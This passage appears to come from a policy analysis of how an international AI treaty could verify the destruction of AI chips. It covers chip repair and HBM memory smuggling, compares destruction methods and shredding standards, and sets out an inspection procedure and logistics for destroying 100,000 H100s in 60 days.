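The two companies could together repair about 8,400 chips a year. If China held 660,000 smuggled chips and 0.45% of them failed for good each year, only about 3,000 would need replacing. The comparison is rough, since the 660,000 is an estimate in H100-equivalents and many of these chips have run continuously for years, but it suggests that workshops return far more chips to service than operators elsewhere write off. A state that stores 30,000 broken chips could therefore repair many of them.

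Destroying only the circuit board would not prevent the chip from being reused. The Tom's Hardware article *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* describes workshops that take the processor and memory off new gaming cards and solder them to boards designed for servers. The evidence is a single leaked video, and the article's figure of thousands of cards a day is a guess. But the process is plausible, and an H100 package is also attached to its board with solder that a workshop can melt.

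### The market for used memory

Taking the memory out of a package is harder. In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the Taiwanese company Faraday was having high-bandwidth memory (HBM) packaged with cheap processors for shipment to China, where someone could remove it. Faraday denied breaking export rules, and its president said it was "impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering", according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*.

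In November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a trade that depends on removing memory from finished packages. US rules ban the sale of separate HBM to China, but whether a finished package can be sold there depends on its processor. Smugglers therefore have Samsung and SK Hynix memory packaged with processors that nobody wants. Workshops in China heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Stan (2026), who had not independently verified the report, writes in *HBM smuggling* that many stacks crack or warp in the process. A broker in Shenzhen said that the price of a stack of HBM3E, a recent type, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year.

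Someone who designs a decoy package can make its memory easy to remove, while Nvidia had no reason to do so in its accelerators. But brokers also sell memory taken from old Nvidia accelerators, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. All of this comes from one report that relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no figures for the volume sold or for how many stacks survive removal.

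A state could salvage enough memory from destroyed chips that an agreement should plan for it. An H200 has six stacks of HBM3E, so 100,000 H200s contain 600,000 stacks, worth $2.4 billion at the broker's price of $4,000 each. A new accelerator needs six to eight stacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips*. If a state destroyed the processors but kept the memory, and cracked half the stacks while removing them, the other 300,000 could equip between 37,500 and 50,000 new chips. Huawei has reportedly told some customers to find their own memory for its next flagship chip, so buyers for salvaged stacks already exist.

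Ordinary server memory is also worth selling. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that the cost of standard memory rose 50% in the last quarter of 2025 alone. The Straits Times' *‘Better than gold’* describes a dealer in Singapore who strips 8-gigabyte memory chips from used laptops for a client in China. A typical H100 server has about 2,000 gigabytes, as much as 250 of those chips. This memory cannot replace HBM, so an agreement could let owners keep it without shortening anyone's breakout time by much.

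### The rule in the MIRI draft

Article V, paragraph 7 of the MIRI draft would close most of these routes on paper. It counts broken, surplus and retired chips as working until the Coalition Technical Body certifies their destruction, and it forbids states to destroy AI chips without oversight. Inspectors would therefore not face the problem they had in Iraq, where they had to verify destruction they had not seen. Crews must use methods that the Technical Body has approved, and the state must send the Body a destruction certificate. Nobody may salvage or resell parts of these chips without the Technical Body's express permission.

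Scher and colleagues leave the technical details to an annex that nobody has written. It would have to list approved methods and specify what may remain afterwards and who signs the certificate. It would also have to define "rendering permanently inoperable", which the paragraph allows as an alternative to destruction. A state could argue that a chip with a blown fuse is permanently inoperable even though its memory is intact.

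The rule on salvage also needs to be clearer. The ban covers components of AI chips, which clearly include memory stacks but may not include the switch chips that connect the modules. The annex could list the parts that owners may keep, such as ordinary processors, server memory and power supplies, and require the destruction of the switch chips and everything in the AI chip package.

The paragraph has no provision for accidents, unlike the INF and CFE protocols. If a fire destroys a server room, the chips still count toward the state's declared stock until someone certifies the remains. That is probably the right default if inspectors come quickly and the annex lets them accept burnt modules as evidence.

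Negotiating the annex could take a long time, because the United States and China can each veto the Technical Body's decisions. A government that wanted to delay destruction could object to every proposed method. The parties would do better to approve at least one method before the agreement takes effect.

### Ways of destroying a chip

The table compares ways to destroy a chip after inspectors have confirmed its identity. The speeds and costs are rough judgements, since no public trial appears to have compared these methods on AI chips.

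| Method | What someone could recover | Speed | Cost | What inspectors can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock by firmware | the whole chip, with other firmware | minutes, many at once | very low | a chip that does not respond |
| Blow a fuse on the chip | memory, board | minutes, many at once | low, if the maker helps | a chip that does not respond |
| Remove the memory | memory, possibly the processor | many minutes per chip | skilled labour | the separated parts |
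| Drill | whatever the drill missed | about a minute per hole | low | holes in the right places |
| Crush | little, if the press hits the whole package | seconds | low | a flattened package with its board |
| Shred to a set size | metals | seconds | a heavy machine | fragments they can sieve |
| Smelt | metals | weeks, including the queue | transport, partly repaid by the metals | material going into a furnace |

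**Firmware and fuses.** A firmware lock on a chip is easy to undo for anyone who obtains firmware without the lock. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Blowing a fuse, a tiny link on the chip that a current burns out permanently, is much harder to reverse. But Nvidia would have to provide a way to blow it, and the company said in 2025 that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them. Inspectors also could not tell a chip with a blown fuse from one with a faulty power circuit, which a workshop could fix.

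Both methods are better suited to the period before destruction. Operators could lock 100,000 chips in a day, and even an imperfect lock would delay a state that wanted to use them again.

**Drilling and crushing.** One hole through the processor die would almost certainly destroy it, because silicon cracks easily and all the die's blocks share the same power supply. The hole would leave the five memory stacks intact, so a crew would have to drill six holes in each H100, or 600,000 for 100,000 chips. An inspector would then have to check that none had missed. A press can crush the whole package in one stroke. Inspectors may still be able to read the serial number on the flattened module, which they could not do after shredding.

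**Shredding and smelting.** A shredder breaks everything in the package at once if it cuts the pieces small enough. Smelting destroys the chip more completely, because copper smelters that accept circuit boards run above 1,200°C and leave only metal and slag. But only a handful of large smelters take this material, and inspectors cannot check afterwards what went into the furnace. Smelting makes most sense as the last stage, when the chips are already in pieces.

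### Standards for drives, but none for AI chips

No published standard appears to define when an AI chip counts as destroyed. The closest standards cover storage media such as hard drives and memory sticks, and aim to stop anyone from reading the data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts methods into three levels in its guidelines on media sanitization. Clearing defeats ordinary recovery tools, purging defeats laboratory techniques, and destroying also makes the device unusable for storage. Under the guidelines, a device can be destroyed by shredding, pulverising, melting or burning, but bending it or shooting a hole through it may leave parts of it readable.

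Other standards set a particle size. The US National Security Agency requires particles of about 2 millimetres for solid-state drives that held classified data. The international standard ISO/IEC 21964 has seven security levels for electronic media. Fragments may be up to 160 square millimetres at the third level and up to 30 square millimetres at the fourth.

The choice between those two levels matters for AI chips because a memory stack covers about 110 square millimetres, so a whole, working stack could come out of a shredder that meets the third level. The fourth level would cut every stack into at least four pieces and every processor die into at least 27. A 2-millimetre rule would cut the die into more than 200, but finer shredding is slower and adds little here, because nobody can build a working processor from fragments of one, whereas fragments of a flash memory chip can still hold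 readable data. A limit of 30 square millimetres would probably be enough, and a treaty body could test this by asking engineers from rival states to salvage something from the residue.

The recycling industry already owns shredders, issues certificates and tracks serial numbers. But the R2 standard, which many American recyclers follow, puts reuse ahead of recycling, while a treaty would require chips to be destroyed even if they still worked. Recyclers also have a strong motive to resell what they should destroy. In 2020, Apple sued a Canadian recycler, GEEP, alleging that it had resold more than 100,000 of the roughly 577,000 devices that Apple had sent it to break up. Apple had found about 18% of the devices still active on mobile networks. GEEP blamed employees who it said had acted on their own.

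Apple could detect this because phones connect to a network. An AI chip in a secret data centre would not be exposed in that way, and it is worth far more than a used phone. A certificate signed only by the recycler would therefore be poor evidence, and inspectors have to be present when the chips are destroyed.

### From the rack to the certificate

A procedure for the missing annex could combine the inspection methods for exported chips with the treaty practice of identifying an item before destroying it:

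1. **Match.** In the data centre, inspectors read the serial number on each module and the number that the chip reports electronically. They compare both with the register and look for labels that someone has moved.
2. **Test.** Each chip answers a cryptographic challenge, if it can, and runs a timed calculation. This excludes dummies like the Super Micro replicas.
3. **Seal.** Staff remove the storage drives and pack the server. Inspectors close the crate with a numbered seal and photograph it.
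4. **Transport.** The Technical Body approves the shipment, and inspectors follow it or track it. On arrival they compare the crates with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report.
5. **Destroy.** At the plant, inspectors check the seals and repeat the match and the test. Workers take out the modules, cut away the packages and feed them into the shredder while inspectors watch.
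6. **Sample.** Inspectors sieve samples of the residue and look for pieces that are too large.
7. **Certify.** Both sides sign a certificate that lists every serial number, and the Technical Body strikes those chips from the register.

NIST's guidelines include a sample certificate that a treaty could use with few changes. It records the device's maker, model and serial number, the method and tool used, how someone verified the result, and who signed. A treaty version would add the seal numbers, the test results and the inspectors' signatures.

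Moving the chips is the riskiest part, because working chips leave a guarded building. Article V allows the Technical Body to require custody records for transfers and gives inspectors access to transport hubs. A crew could avoid most of the risk by crushing the packages before they leave the data centre. Recyclers already drive truck-mounted shredders to customers who do not want to send their drives away, and a truck-mounted press could be used the same way. Gathering chips at declared sites would mean fewer stops for the truck, and a version of the MIRI draft on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It notes that it would make the chips easier to destroy.

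Inspectors should check the shredder as carefully as the chips. Before work starts, they should look inside the machine and follow the conveyor to the bins to make sure nothing can leave by a side exit. Weighing the material before and after shredding is a useful extra check but cannot replace watching the process. If the scales are accurate to 0.5%, a crew that processes 1,667 chips a day could remove eight each day without a detectable difference in weight, or about 500 in 60 days.

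Sieving is more precise. A sieve with 6-millimetre holes would hold back any intact memory stack, even one that fell edge-on, and let through most fragments of 30 square millimetres or less. Long, thin fragments might get stuck, but inspectors could examine those by hand. A sieve at the end of the conveyor could screen the whole output, so inspectors would not need to rely on samples.

Chips that are already dead cause the most trouble, because a state could buy broken H100s and hand them in instead of working ones, and the test could not tell the difference. If 2% of 100,000 chips do not work, up to 2,000 could be swaps with forged serial numbers. An X-ray would not reveal them, because the silicon would be genuine. Inspectors could compare the date each chip stopped running jobs with the operator's repair records. They could also be suspicious of any chip that passed a test at the baseline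 inspection and died shortly before its destruction. The agreement could remove dead chips from the register without counting them towards the number a state has promised to destroy. A state that swapped chips would then gain hidden chips but no credit, and a high rate of dead chips would be a reason to look more closely.

### Data, trade secrets and waste

Baker expected AI chip users to fear that inspections would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs. Destruction should worry them less than inspection of a running data centre. The owner can remove and destroy the storage drives without foreign inspectors present, and HBM and ordinary server memory lose their contents soon after the power goes off. Small amounts of permanent storage on the boards hold firmware, settings and sometimes keys, so owners would want those parts shredded as well.

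The functional test is harder to arrange because owners would not want to run a foreign inspector's program on their machines, and inspectors would not trust a program chosen by the owner. The two sides could examine a small test program together, agree on its digital fingerprint, and run it on servers with no drives or network connection. If the owner is still worried, the test can wait until the server reaches the plant, although inspectors would then lose the check at the rack.

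Inspectors could also learn about the hardware. A government that can buy an H100 would learn little from the remains of one, but Google and Amazon design chips that they do not sell as loose hardware, and a military may have its own designs. An electron microscope can still reveal the circuit layout in a fragment 5 millimetres across. The host should therefore keep all the residue, with samples under both sides' seals, and send everything to a smelter after an agreed period.

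The waste can be harmful but is manageable. Circuit boards contain flame retardants that can form toxic dioxins if they burn incompletely, and some have lead in their solder or beryllium in their connectors. Shredding them produces metal and glass-fibre dust, so workers need sealed machines and filters. Lithium cells can start fires in a shredder. The United States exempts shredded circuit boards bound for recycling from its main waste rules if they are in closed containers and contain no lithium batteries or mercury switches.

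Shipping the waste across borders adds paperwork, because since January 2025 the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in waste, has required the importing country's consent for nearly all electronic waste. The United States is not a party to it, which complicates its shipments to most countries that have smelters. An agreement could avoid part of the problem by requiring that the packages be cut from the boards before fine shredding. A package weighs under 200 grams, so 100,000 of them weigh at most 20 tonnes, while the 12,500 servers they came from weigh about 1,600 tonnes. But the packages must go straight into the shredder, because a repair workshop could use loose ones.

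### 100,000 chips in 60 days

If a state agrees to destroy 100,000 H100s in 60 days, and the chips are in eight-chip servers, it has to process 12,500 servers, or about 208 servers (1,667 chips) a day. Crated, a day's servers fill roughly three shipping containers. A plant working 16 hours a day has to process one server about every four and a half minutes. The times per server below are assumptions.

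| Step at the plant | Time per server | What 208 servers a day require |
|---|---|---|
| Check seals and serial numbers | 10 minutes | 3 teams |
| Functional test, all eight chips at once | 1 hour | 13 test bays |
| Take out the modules and heat sinks | 30 minutes | 7 workbenches |
| Cut off the packages and shred them | 5 minutes | 2 machines |
| Complete the certificate | 5 minutes | 2 desks |

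This is the workload of a medium-sized recycling plant. The 13 test bays would draw about 130 kilowatts, roughly as much as 100 H100s running in their servers. Testing every chip is therefore practical here, though it would not be in a working data centre. With 11 inspectors on each of two shifts and cover for days off, the plant would need about 30 inspectors, the same number the Americans kept at Votkinsk.

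The schedule has little slack. If breakdowns stop work for six days, the crew has to process about 231 servers on each remaining day. The plant also needs a limit on how many chips can wait there. If trucks kept arriving during a week's breakdown, nearly 12,000 working chips would pile up in one building, and anyone who connected them could complete a banned training run in about a day. Inspectors should stop deliveries when the queue exceeds two or three days' work and make sure the waiting area lacks the power and cooling to run the chips.

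Destruction also takes effect gradually. On day 30 the state still has 50,000 of the chips, which could complete a banned run in under six hours. Switching off and sealing all 12,500 servers on the first day would reduce that risk until their chips are shredded.

Destroying the chips would be affordable. Even at $500 per server for staff, machines and transport, the total would be $6.25 million, about 0.2% of the $3.1 billion that the chips would cost at the 2025 price. A plant that kept up the same pace all year would destroy about 600,000 chips. If the United States had 15 million H100-equivalents and agreed to destroy half, it would need about 12 such plants for a year to shred H100s, or five to shred B200s. A state that chose its oldest chips would need more plants, because about three A100s have as much computing power as one H100.
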